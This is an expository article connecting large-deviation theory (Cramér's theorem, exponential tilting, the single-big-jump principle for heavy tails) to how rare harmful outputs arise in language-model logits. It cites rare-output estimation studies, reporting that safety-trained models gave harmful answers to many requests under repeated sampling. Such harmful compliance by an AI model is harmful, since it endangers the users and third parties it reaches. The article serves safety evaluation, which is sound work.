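# Many small deviations or one big jump: how rare harmful outputs arise in neural networks

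## Rare outputs as large sums

A sum of many random quantities can be unusually large in two ways. Most of the quantities may be a little larger than usual, or one may be enormous while the rest are ordinary. Adam Wierman's *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* illustrates the difference with an imaginary poll of 50 students, whose heights sum to about 300 feet and whose Instagram followers sum to 1,025,000. Both totals are high for a class of that size. The total height is probably high because most of the students are a little taller than usual, while the follower total is probably high because one student has an enormous number of followers.

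Wierman's answer for the heights is that many students were just over six feet tall. Fifty students who were each 5 feet 9 inches, roughly the average for an American man, would have a combined height of 287.5 feet, which is 12.5 feet less than this class. Spread evenly, the extra 12.5 feet adds three inches to each student. If one student accounted for all of it, that student would be more than 18 feet tall.

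Wierman explains the follower total by one celebrity in the class. If an ordinary student has 500 followers, the class should have 25,000, and one account could easily hold the missing million. Spreading the total evenly would take 50 students with 20,500 followers each, which is much harder to believe. He calls the first pattern the "conspiracy principle" and the second the "catastrophe principle", or the principle of a single big jump.

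A language model's harmful outputs raise the same puzzle, because the score behind each output is also a sum.

### How a language model scores a token

A language model extends a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a list called the residual stream for each position in the text. This list starts as a fixed vector for the token at that position, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the model refines its representation step by step in this way rather than computing the answer all at once at the end.

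After the last layer the model multiplies the final list, *h*, by a table of weights called the unembedding matrix, which has one row *wₜ* for every token *t* in the vocabulary. The result is one number per token, the token's logit:

zₜ = h · wₜ

A higher logit means a more probable token. Since *h* is itself the starting vector plus everything the layers added, the multiplication distributes over the parts:

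zₜ = (start · wₜ) + (layer 1 · wₜ) + (layer 2 · wₜ) + …

Each term is a positive or negative contribution to the score. Interpretability researchers call this decomposition direct logit attribution. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also splits each layer's attention output by attention head (a component that moves information between positions) and by the prompt token the information came from. This makes it possible to compare the direct contributions of different parts of the prompt.

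Treating a token's logit as a sum of component contributions ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling that the model applies before the unembedding step, and credits each component only with its direct effect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes what the direct effect leaves out. The rescaling is fairly harmless, since at any one step it is about the same for every head. Later attention heads cause larger errors because they can amplify or cancel an earlier head's contribution, so the direct figure may have the wrong sign. Later nonlinear layers (MLPs) cause the largest errors because they can turn an output unrelated to the target token into support for it. The sum is therefore exact as a description of the last step, for most models, but only approximate as an account of which earlier component was responsible.

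### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Layers and heads are convenient units, but they seldom stand for anything a person would recognise. Researchers therefore prefer to split activations into features. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for a recognisable property of the input; Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. In the simplest model the activation vector is a weighted sum,

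h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i* and *fᵢ* its strength on the present input, usually zero.

Networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, which is what superposition means. A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some of the feature directions must overlap. Anyone who reads off feature *i* by projecting *h* onto its direction (taken to have length one) then gets

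h · dᵢ = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ(dⱼ · dᵢ)

and the second part is interference from whichever other features are present. It is a sum of many terms, most of them small, so a reading can be high although the feature itself is absent.

Superposition works because features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present on any one input. Shi and colleagues describe the smallest case, two features sharing a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The unembedding matrix is also a linear decoder, so it seems that interference left in the final activations goes straight into the logits, though this is an inference from the toy case.

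A trained network's features are not known in advance. Researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network trained to reconstruct activations from a large set of learned directions while using only a few at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, presents it as a form of dictionary learning, the general problem of expressing dense vectors as sparse combinations of unknown vectors.

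*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits the difference between two tokens' logits into a sum of contributions. A sparse autoencoder trained on the rows of the unembedding matrix expresses each token's row as a combination of shared directions plus a remainder. Each direction's contribution is how much more the first token's row uses it than the second's, multiplied by how strongly the activation vector points along it. On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the small model Qwen3.5-2B gave "bug" a logit 20.37 higher than "insect". The directions contributed 20.43 and the remainder −0.06. The directions that contributed most were related to software defects.

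That remainder is usually small. Over 8,009 such differences in six models, the median error was 10.1% of the difference, and the reconstruction ranked the wrong token higher in about 7% of cases. He and colleagues also left two Gemma-4 models out of this comparison because those models apply a nonlinear function to their logits after the unembedding step, so the sum is no longer exact.

Shi and colleagues report that a sparse autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several, even while scoring well on the usual tests. One strong contribution would then look like several moderate ones, so the number of contributions counted may depend partly on the autoencoder's dictionary.

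### The margin

A high logit does not by itself produce a token, since another token's logit may be higher still. What counts is the margin, the target's logit minus the highest logit among the alternatives:

mₜ = zₜ − maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ

If the model always picks its top-scoring token, it outputs *t* exactly when *mₜ* > 0. (He and colleagues use "margin" more loosely, for the difference between any two tokens' scores.) For a fixed rival *r*, the difference is h · (wₜ − wᵣ), which is again a sum of contributions. But the strongest rival changes from input to input, so the margin is the smallest of many such sums, and the model outputs *t* only if all of them are positive.

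The randomness comes from the input, since users send many different texts and the contributions vary with them. A rare output occurs when the margin, which is nearly always far below zero, ends up above it. Wu and Hilton (2024) study the event in this form in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and call the task of finding its probability low probability estimation. Chat systems usually add a second source of randomness by sampling the next token according to the logits. The definition also covers this case, because adding independent Gumbel noise to every logit and taking the highest gives the same odds as sampling. The noise then counts as one more contribution.

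A harmful answer is longer than one token, but the margin describes a single step, such as the first word of a reply, where a model begins either to refuse or to comply.

### Light and heavy tails

Whether a large total comes from a conspiracy or a single big jump depends mostly on how quickly very large values of the individual parts become improbable. The tail probability of a random quantity *X* is P(X > x), the chance that it exceeds a level *x*, considered as *x* grows. *X* is light-tailed if this chance falls at least exponentially fast, that is, if

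P(X > x) ≤ C e^(−μx)

for some positive constants *C* and *μ*. It is heavy-tailed if no such bound holds, however small one makes *μ*. An equivalent test uses the moment generating function, the average value of e^(sX). For light-tailed quantities it is finite for small positive *s*, which permits exponential tilting, a reweighting that makes a rare total typical. For heavy-tailed ones it is infinite for every positive *s*.

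Heights are light-tailed, like anything that follows a bell curve. Follower counts are closer to a Pareto distribution, whose tail probability falls as a power of *x*. An exponential quantity with mean 2 has a 1 in 148 chance of exceeding 10, and a Pareto quantity with the same mean (minimum 1, tail falling as 1/x²) has a 1 in 100 chance. A modest sample would hardly reveal that difference. But the chance of exceeding 100 is about 2 in 10²² for the exponential quantity and 1 in 10,000 for the Pareto quantity, a difference of about eighteen orders of magnitude.

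The exponential distribution is the boundary between heavy-tailed and light-tailed distributions. Wierman's slides illustrate this with the Weibull family, whose tail probability is e^(−(x/λ)^k). A Weibull distribution is exponential when *k* = 1, heavy-tailed when *k* is below 1, and lighter-tailed than the exponential when *k* is above 1.

The word "subexponential" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. In work on heavy tails, it names a class of heavy-tailed distributions for which a large sum is almost always due to its largest term. The "sub" refers to the tail probability decaying more slowly than an exponential. In work on concentration inequalities, which machine-learning theorists use constantly, a subexponential variable is one whose tail is no heavier than an exponential's. The exponential distribution is subexponential only in the second sense, and the Pareto only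 in the first. A theorem about "subexponential contributions" can therefore mean either that single big jumps dominate or that they are under control, and only the definition in the paper shows which.

### Why very rare outputs matter

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a harmful output with a one-in-a-million chance per query appears about once a day on average at a million queries a day. At a billion queries a day, it appears about a thousand times. Billions of queries a day is the realistic scale, since OpenAI alone had more than a billion active users by July 2026, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

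Tests before release cover far fewer queries than a model receives in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, so a model can pass and still fail every day in use. Testing only one answer per request can also miss harmful behavior. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models that had been through safety training. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most probable answer, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they drew 10,000 answers to each request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

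Developers have begun to test at larger scale. OpenAI now previews new models on realistic conversation contexts before release, as described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). According to AlgeriaTech, the method's typical estimate is within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, but it cannot reliably detect behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur nearly 5,000 times daily. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) regard this difficulty in measuring very rare behaviours as a general limit of direct evaluation. If the true probability is much smaller than one over the number of samples, the count is almost always zero, and, as Wu and Hilton point out, we cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰ using a count of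 zero.

Wu and Hilton worry mainly that the rare inputs behind a bad output can become much more common when the population of users changes, especially when some users deliberately search for such inputs.

When an output is too rare to show up in samples, any claim about its probability has to extrapolate from contributions in their ordinary range. The exponential and Pareto examples above show how wrong the result can be if we assume the wrong tail. Researchers have done little direct testing of whether rare harmful outputs in large models occur because one contribution to the score becomes extreme or because many contributions each shift a little in the same direction.

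## Many small deviations in light-tailed sums

Mathematicians worked out the light-tailed case because insurers needed to know how likely the sum of many claims was to become dangerously large. The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér presented an answer in Geneva in 1937 and published it the next year, in a paper that Hugo Touchette later translated as *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (2018). The central limit theorem already gave a normal approximation for the sum of *n* independent terms, but only for deviations of order √n. Cramér wanted the probability of much larger deviations, which grow in proportion to *n*.

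The normal approximation can be badly wrong for large deviations of light-tailed sums. For example, the sum of 100 independent exponential terms, each with mean 1, has mean 100 and standard deviation 10. A total of 200 or more is therefore at least ten standard deviations above the mean, and the normal approximation gives it a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. The true probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, more than 200 million times larger.

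### Cramér's theorem

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent terms with the same distribution as *X*, let Sₙ be their total, and let M(λ) = E[e^(λX)] be the moment generating function. The rate function is

I(a) = sup over λ of [λa − log M(λ)]

where "sup" means the largest value the bracket can reach or approach. If M(λ) is finite for λ near zero and *a* is greater than the mean of *X*, then as *n* grows

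(1/n) log P(Sₙ ≥ na) → −I(a)

The probability that the terms average at least *a* is therefore roughly e^(−nI(a)), where I(a) is zero at the mean and grows as *a* moves away from it.

Half of the theorem follows from Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity *Y* that is never negative: P(Y ≥ c) ≤ E[Y]/c. The reason is that the outcomes with *Y* at or above *c* contribute at least c × P(Y ≥ c) to the average by themselves. For any positive λ, Sₙ is at least *na* exactly when e^(λSₙ) is at least e^(λna), so

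P(Sₙ ≥ na) ≤ e^(−λna) E[e^(λSₙ)] = e^(−λna) M(λ)ⁿ = e^(−n[λa − log M(λ)])

The first equality holds because the terms are independent, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, and the λ that maximizes the bracket gives the tightest one, the Chernoff bound e^(−nI(a)). It holds for every *n*, not only in the limit, so it can serve as a guarantee.

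The rate function depends on the whole distribution of the terms, not only on their mean and variance. For standard normal terms it is a²/2. For exponential terms with mean 1 it is a − 1 − log a, which is 0.307 at a = 2, while a normal approximation with the same mean and variance gives 0.5. Over 100 terms, these rates give e^(−30.7) and e^(−50), and this difference accounts for most of the error in the example above.

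### Exponential tilting

The other half of the theorem is that the Chernoff bound is not wasteful, at least in the exponent. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, prove it by exponential tilting. If *X* has density p(x), the tilted density is

p_λ(x) = e^(λx) p(x) / M(λ)

Tilting makes large values more likely and small ones less likely, and dividing by M(λ) makes the total probability 1 again. The mean of the tilted distribution is the derivative of log M(λ), which increases with λ, so one can usually choose λ to make the mean equal to *a*. Tilting a standard normal distribution moves its mean from 0 to λ without changing its shape. An exponential distribution with mean 1 becomes an exponential with mean 1/(1 − λ).

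When the *n* terms are drawn from the tilted distribution with mean *a*, their sum Sₙ is typically near *na*. Each outcome's original probability is its tilted probability times M(λ)ⁿe^(−λSₙ). For sums between *na* and na + √n, this factor is at least e^(−nI(a) − λ√n), and by the central limit theorem the tilted probability of that range approaches a positive constant. So for large *n*, the original probability of the range is at least a constant times e^(−nI(a) − λ√n). After taking logarithms and dividing by *n*, the √n term tends to zero, so the lower bound matches the upper bound. Rare-event simulation uses the same change of distribution to sample outcomes that would otherwise almost never appear.

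Tilting also describes the individual terms when the rare total occurs. Broniatowski and Cao (2013), in *Light tails*, give the simplest version of this result, the Gibbs conditioning principle. Given that the average is at least *a*, the distribution of any one term approaches the tilted distribution with mean *a* as *n* grows. In the same limit, any fixed number of terms behave like independent draws from that distribution.

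Tilting multiplies the probability of every outcome with the same total by the same factor, so the original and tilted distributions give the same conditional probabilities once the total is fixed. A total of *na* is typical under the tilted distribution, so conditioning on it barely changes the tilted distribution of any one term.

The tilted distribution is also the least improbable way to reach the total. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) explains that, among all distributions with a mean of at least *a*, the tilted one is closest to the original in relative entropy, a measure of how improbable it is that samples from the original would look like samples from the other distribution. Its relative entropy is exactly I(a), so the rate function measures, per term, how improbable it is for the whole set to shift.

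Cator and Ferrari (2025), in *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables*, proved the principle for independent terms with different distributions on the non-negative integers, provided that each is log-concave (the ratio of successive probabilities never increases) and that the total keeps enough variability as terms are added. The same λ tilts every term. If the terms are normal instead, tilting raises the mean of a term with variance σ² by λσ², so the more variable terms shift further.

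### A sum of 100 normal terms

The sum of 100 independent standard normal terms is normal with standard deviation 10, so a total of at least 50, or an average of at least 0.5, is a five-standard-deviation event. Its exact probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The rate function at 0.5 is 0.125, so the Chernoff bound is e^(−100 × 0.125) = e^(−12.5), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is about 13 times the exact probability.

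Cramér's theorem allows such a gap because it concerns only the exponent. *Some Refinements of Large Deviation Tail Probabilities* (Györfi, Harremoës and Tusnády, 2012) starts from a more exact formula by Bahadur and Rao, which divides the exponential by λ√(2πnV), where *V* is the variance of the tilted distribution. With λ = 0.5 and *V* = 1, the divisor is about 12.5 and the estimate becomes 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, within 4% of the exact value. As terms are added, the prefactor has less effect on −log P divided by *n*, which is 0.151 at 100 terms and 0.1255 at 10,000, close to the 0.125 that Cramér's theorem gives as the limit.

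The probability density of independent standard normal terms is proportional to e^(−E), where E is half the sum of their squares. Suppose 100 such terms total 50. If *k* of them share the total equally while the others stay near zero, E is 1250/k. This gives 12.5 when all 100 terms share the total and 125 when ten terms are at 5 each. There are about 10¹³ ways to choose the ten, but this offsets only about 30 of the 125. One term reaches 50 alone with probability about e^(−1250), or 10⁻⁵⁴³. Practically every total above 50 therefore comes from a small rise in all the terms.

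Inspecting the terms one by one would reveal very little. In a rare set, one whose total is at least 50, each term has a mean of about 0.52 and a standard deviation of almost 1. About 93% of its terms lie between −2 and 2, compared with about 95% in an ordinary set. If a term were equally likely to come from either kind of set, someone who saw only that term could guess which kind correctly at most about 60% of the time. The largest of the 100 terms averages about 3.0 in a rare set and 2.5 in an ordinary one, but about one ordinary set in eight also contains a term above 3.

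The terms are unusual as a set. About 70 of them are positive instead of the usual 50, and the sum of all the terms is five standard deviations above its mean.

With other light-tailed terms, the event is easier to detect from individual terms. In the exponential example, when the total is 200, each term is roughly exponential with mean 2, and the largest averages a little over 10. An ordinary set contains a term that large only about three times in a thousand. Still, the largest term makes up only about 5% of the total, its usual share.

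Terms with tails lighter than exponential can become even more alike. Broniatowski and Cao consider averages that go to infinity as *n* grows. Under their regularity conditions, which cover Weibull terms with *k* above 1, every term then differs from the average by an amount that is small relative to the average. They call this "democratic localization".

### What fails without each premise

These results assume that the moment generating function is finite near zero, which rules out heavy-tailed terms. For those, Markov's inequality gives an infinite upper bound, and the tilted density does not exist because its denominator, M(λ), is infinite. A large average then usually comes from one very large term, as *Large Deviations for Weighted Sums of Stretched Exponential Random Variables* (2014) explains. Some light-tailed distributions also have a tilted mean that cannot exceed a certain value.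 If the required average is higher, a single term tends to account for the excess.

Independence matters at least as much. If a common factor gives every pair of the 100 normal terms a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of the total rises from 100 to 199, and the probability of reaching 50 rises nearly 700-fold, from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. With a correlation of 0.1, the probability is 6.5%. At this correlation, as more terms are added, the probability that the average exceeds 0.5 levels off near 5.7% instead of falling exponentially.

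If the terms had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, each would still look ordinary, but a common factor would have shifted many of them slightly. At a total of 50, this factor is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and accounts for about 46 of the 50. Such common factors seem likely in a network, because it computes all its contributions from the same input.

The result for independent terms extends to some dependent terms. *The large and moderate deviations approach in geometric functional analysis* (Prochno, 2024) includes the standard extension, the Gärtner–Ellis theorem, which replaces log M(λ) with the limit of (1/n) log E[e^(λSₙ)], provided that this limit exists and is well behaved. Terms whose correlations fade quickly with distance can meet these conditions. If all the terms share a common factor, (1/n) log E[e^(λSₙ)] grows without limit as terms are added,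 so the theorem does not apply.

Finally, there must be many terms of comparable size. Moderate differences in size change the probability of a large total, but such a total still comes from many small deviations. *Cramér's theorem is atypical* (Gantert, Kim and Ramanan, 2015) studies sums of terms whose tails fall faster than exponentially. Each term has its own weight, as activations do when a model multiplies them by a row of the unembedding matrix. Almost every choice of weights gives the same rate function, but it generally differs from the one for equal weights. For terms with density proportional to e^(−|x|^β), unequal weights make large totals more likely if β is between 1 and 2, where the tails are heavier than normal but still light, and less likely if β is above 2. If β is 2, the terms are normal and the weights don't affect the rate function.

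The tilted approximation can fail when the terms are extremely unequal. Cator and Ferrari point out that if the variances of normal terms shrink so quickly that their sum stays finite, the conditional distribution of a term does not approach the tilted one as more terms are added. Fixing the total reduces each term's variance, but tilting does not.

Suppose one term in the 100-term example has a standard deviation of 10 and the other 99 have a standard deviation of 1. When the total is 50, the high-variance term averages about 25 and each of the others about 0.25. Although every term is normally distributed, the high-variance term supplies about half of the rare total while being only about 2.5 of its own standard deviations from its mean.

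## One big jump in heavy-tailed sums

Heavy-tailed terms behave like the high-variance term in the previous example, even when they all have the same distribution. Nair and colleagues illustrate this with earthquake deaths. In 2010, one earthquake in Haiti caused about 316,000 of the estimated 320,627 earthquake deaths worldwide, or more than 98%. In 2011, the Tōhoku earthquake in Japan caused 20,896 of the 22,053 deaths, or about 95%.

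### The subexponential class

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent, non-negative terms with the same distribution as *X*, and let Sₙ be their total. The distribution is subexponential, in the heavy-tailed sense, if for every *n* of 2 or more

P(Sₙ > x) / P(X > x) → n as x → ∞

For large *x*, the total is therefore about *n* times as likely to exceed *x* as any given term is. The same is true of the largest term. If *p* is the chance that one term exceeds *x*, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to *np* when *p* is small. So

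P(Sₙ > x) ≈ n P(X > x) ≈ P(max(X₁, …, Xₙ) > x)

Since the terms are non-negative, the total exceeds *x* whenever the largest term does. For very high *x*, the two events also have nearly the same probability, so a total above *x* almost always contains a single term above *x*. This is the formal version of the catastrophe principle. Nair and colleagues define the conspiracy principle by the opposite limit, in which P(max > x) / P(Sₙ > x) tends to zero.

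Čistyakov (1964) introduced the class in *Theorem on Sums of Independent Random Positive Variables* and proved that the ratio tends to *n* for every *n* exactly when it tends to 2 for two terms, so it is enough to check two terms. Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary (2005) write in *The principle of a single big jump* that the class includes all the heavy-tailed distributions common in applications, such as power laws, lognormal distributions (where the logarithm follows a bell curve) and Weibull distributions with *k* below 1. Some heavy-tailed distributions fall outside the class, but Nair and colleagues call them "rather pathological".

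Every subexponential distribution has a long tail, which means that P(X > x + y) / P(X > x) tends to 1 as *x* grows, for any fixed *y*. A term that exceeds a very high level will therefore probably exceed a slightly higher one. For example, if P(X > t) = t⁻³, a term above 1,000 has a 97% chance of being above 1,010. An exponential term with mean 1 has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of exceeding a level by 10 once it is above that level, however high the level is.

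### Why one large term beats two fairly large ones

The proof for two power-law terms is short. Suppose *X* and *Y* are independent, and each exceeds *t* with probability t^(−α) for *t* of at least 1. Their sum exceeds *x* whenever either of them does, so

P(X + Y > x) ≥ 2x^(−α) − x^(−2α)

For an upper bound, choose a small fraction δ. If the sum exceeds *x*, then either one term exceeds (1 − δ)x or both exceed δx, because a term of at most (1 − δ)x leaves more than δx for the other to supply. Hence

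P(X + Y > x) ≤ 2[(1 − δ)x]^(−α) + (δx)^(−2α)

The last term is the chance that both are fairly large. Relative to x^(−α), it shrinks to zero as *x* grows, for any fixed δ > 0. The rest is 2(1 − δ)^(−α) times x^(−α), and a small enough δ brings that factor as close to 2 as we like. With α = 3, x = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the lower and upper bounds are 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁹.

The argument compares the probability that one term reaches a large total alone with the probability that two terms each contribute half. With α = 3, a given term exceeds 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁹, while two given terms both exceed 500 with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. For exponential terms with mean 1, the probability that one exceeds *x* and the probability that both exceed *x*/2 each equal e^(−x), so a single jump has no such advantage. For normal terms, two equal contributions are much more likely than a single jump.

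If the tails fall at different rates, the term with the heavier tail accounts for nearly all of the large sums. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (Hazra, 2011) covers weighted sums of independent terms that share a power-law distribution with tail exponent α. When the weights are positive, the probability that a given term caused a very large sum is proportional to its weight raised to the power α. With α = 3, a term with weight 2 is therefore eight times as likely to cause a very large sum as a term with weight 1. If a weight is negative, the term's lower tail matters instead of its upper tail. A logit is also a weighted sum, so if activations were independent and had power-law tails, the largest entries in a token's unembedding row would account for a share of its very large logits far out of proportion to their number.

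### A sum of 100 Pareto terms

A sum has 100 independent terms, each with P(X > t) = t⁻³ for t ≥ 1. Each term has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so the sum has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 8.7. A sum of 250 is about 11.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal approximation puts the probability of exceeding it at about 4 × 10⁻³¹. The true probability is about 10⁻⁴. Exponential terms, shifted and scaled to have the same mean and standard deviation, would give only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

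The formula n P(X > x) is too crude here. At x = 250 it gives 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 16 times too small, because it ignores the roughly 150 that the other 99 terms supply without doing anything unusual. Nair and colleagues prove a version that allows for this. For power-law terms with mean μ and α above 1, and for any *a* above μ,

P(Sₙ > an) ≈ n P(X > (a − μ)n)

and the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as *n* grows. One term has to supply only the excess over the usual total, which is 100 in this example, so the estimate is 100 × 100⁻³ = 10⁻⁴. The two formulas agree when the total is so large that 150 hardly matters. At 15,000 they differ by only 3%.

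The lower bound in their proof comes from the case in which one term supplies slightly more than the total excess bn (with b = a − μ) while the others stay near their mean. The upper bound requires showing that all other cases are negligible. If one term is large but clearly less than bn, the others must make up a difference proportional to *n*, which the law of large numbers makes unlikely. If no term exceeds a small multiple τn, a concentration inequality limits the probability to roughly n^(−b/2τ), at least when α is above 2. A single jump has a probability of order n^(1−α), so the case without a large term is negligible when τ is small enough.

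In the 100-term example, the probability that two terms both exceed 50, and so share the excess about equally, is 3 × 10⁻⁷, about 1/300 of the probability that one term supplies all of it.

The central limit theorem still applies to these terms, so the normal approximation holds for smaller deviations. Vogel (2022), in *Quantitative bounds for large deviations of heavy tailed random variables*, summarises where the changeover lies. For α above 2, the single-jump formula holds once the excess is larger than about √(α − 2) × √(n log n) standard deviations of one term. In the example, that is an excess of about 19, or a total of 169. The normal approximation gives a 1.4% chance of exceeding this total, and the single-jump formula gives 1.5%. For a total of 180, they give 0.03% and 0.4%.

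### One extreme term and 99 ordinary ones

Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*, worked out how all *n* terms of a heavy-tailed sum are distributed when the total is very large. As *n* grows, the n − 1 smaller terms become indistinguishable from ordinary independent draws. The largest behaves like a draw from the original distribution given that it is extreme, and it is equally likely to be any of the *n* terms. With light tails, conditioning on a large total changes the distribution of every term.

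Vogel turns this into a sampling method that draws n − 1 ordinary terms and one from the extreme tail, then inserts the extreme term at a random position. He also bounds the difference between the method's distribution and the true conditional distribution, but for some distributions the bound shrinks slowly. For integer-valued power-law terms with α = 1.5 and an excess proportional to *n*, it falls only about as fast as n^(−1/10), though the actual error may be smaller.

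In the 100-term example, the recipe gives 99 terms that sum to about 148.5, so the remaining term must exceed about 101.5. The median of that term is about 128. The largest of the other 99 is typically about 5, as is the largest term in an ordinary set. The extreme term makes up a little under half of the total but nearly all of the excess over 150.

A randomly chosen term almost always has an ordinary value. If it were equally likely to come from a rare or an ordinary set, someone who saw it could correctly guess which kind at most about 50.5% of the time, compared with 60% in the normal example. Someone who saw the largest term could tell almost every time, because only about one ordinary set in 10,000 contains a term above 100.

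Totals that pass the threshold often pass it by a lot. A total above 250 has about a 1 in 8 chance of also being above 350, which doubles the excess. In the example with 100 normal terms, a total above 50 has about a 3 in 10¹⁷ chance of also being above 100. Armendáriz and Loulakis show that such large overshoots are typical of power laws. For lognormal terms and Weibull terms with *k* below 1, the overshoot is roughly exponential and small compared with the jump itself.

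### From branching processes to insurance

According to Cline and Hsing (2022, *Large Deviation Probabilities for Sums of Random Variables*), heavy-tailed distributions first received attention in this field in the 1960s. Čistyakov developed his theorem to study age-dependent branching processes, which model populations whose members have random lifetimes and random numbers of offspring. Armendáriz and Loulakis credit C. C. Heyde and A. V. Nagaev with the classical results showing that a large deviation of a heavy-tailed sum is typically caused by one term.

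Insurance mathematicians then applied the idea to the problem that had motivated Cramér, the probability that an insurer is ruined. Suppose an insurer starts with a reserve *y* and gains *a* per period on average, after paying claims. It is ruined if its cumulative losses ever exceed *y*. When claims are light-tailed, ruin typically follows a run of relatively small claims, and its probability falls exponentially as the reserve grows.

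For heavy-tailed losses, Foss and colleagues explain the standard result, the Pakes–Veraverbeke theorem, by a single jump. After *n* ordinary periods, the reserve has grown to about y + na, so the insurer is ruined if the next loss is larger than that. Adding up these probabilities over all periods gives approximately

P(ruin) ≈ (1/a) ∫ from y to ∞ of P(loss > z) dz

If the chance of a claim above *z* falls as z⁻³, the ruin probability falls as y⁻², where *y* is the reserve, so doubling the reserve only divides the probability by four. With light-tailed claims, doubling the reserve roughly squares the probability, so 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1 in a million.

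Asmussen and Klüppelberg (1996), in *Large deviations results for subexponential tails, with applications to insurance risk*, described the insurer's whole path up to ruin. They concluded that their results confirm the "folklore" that ruin happens "as result of one big jump". Nair and colleagues find the same principle in Čistyakov's paper, although the phrase "single big jump" became popular only recently.

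### Disagreement over the definition

The phrase still has no agreed meaning, as Lehtomaa (2018) points out in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*. Some authors use it whenever one variable dominates a sum, while others use it only for subexponential distributions or generalisations of them. Hazra applies it to sums with a fixed number of terms, where the sum and the maximum have the same tail. Nair and colleagues reserve it for their theorem about a growing number of terms, and that theorem does not hold for every subexponential distribution.

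Lehtomaa prefers to look at how the total is divided among the terms. Suppose two independent terms add up to exactly *d*. If one term's share of *d* tends to be close to 0 or 1 as *d* grows, there is a single big jump. If its share tends to one half, the terms contribute equally. This is closer to what we want to know about a network's output score, namely whether one contribution makes up most of it.

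By this definition, a light-tailed distribution can also produce a single big jump. Lehtomaa's example has a density proportional to e^(−x−√x), which falls faster than an exponential. The probability density of a split into *u* and d − u is proportional to

e^(−u−√u) × e^(−(d−u)−√(d−u)) = e^(−d) × e^(−(√u + √(d−u)))

The factor e^(−d) is the same for every split, so the relative likelihood of a split depends only on the sum of the square roots. That sum is smallest, and the split most likely, when one term contributes all of *d*. At *d* = 100, the sum is 10 for that split and 14.1 for an even split between two terms, so the even split is about 60 times less likely. This ratio grows with *d*.

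Changing the sign of the square root gives a density proportional to e^(−x+√x). Its tail is heavier, but the two terms now tend to contribute equally. The outcome depends on whether the logarithm of the density eventually curves upwards, which favours unequal splits, or downwards, which favours equal ones, and not just on how heavy the tail is. For an exponential distribution the logarithm is a straight line, so every split is equally likely.

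The definitions classify the density proportional to e^(−x−√x) differently. When the sum S₂ of two such terms exceeds a very large *x*, one term supplies almost all of it, but that term usually falls just short of *x*, and a modest value of the other makes up the difference. The ratio P(max > x) / P(S₂ > x) therefore tends to about 0.23, whereas the catastrophe principle requires 1 and the conspiracy principle requires 0.

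## What decides between the two, and the cases in between

The curvature test for two terms also works for any number of terms. It amounts to comparing two costs, where the cost of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability, so that the costs of independent events add up. Suppose that each of *n* independent terms exceeds a high level *t* with probability e^(−t^β). This is the Weibull tail from the first section, with λ = 1 and β in place of *k*. If one term supplies a large total *x* alone, the cost is x^β. If all *n* terms supply x/n each, the cost is

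n × (x/n)^β = n^(1−β) x^β

Sharing is therefore more likely than a single jump when β is above 1 and less likely when β is below 1. With 100 terms, the negative log-probability of sharing is a hundredth of that of a single jump at β = 2 and ten times as large at β = 1/2. An intermediate number of terms is never the most likely, because the negative log-probability of sharing among *k* terms, k^(1−β) x^β, either falls or rises all the way from k = 1 to k = n.

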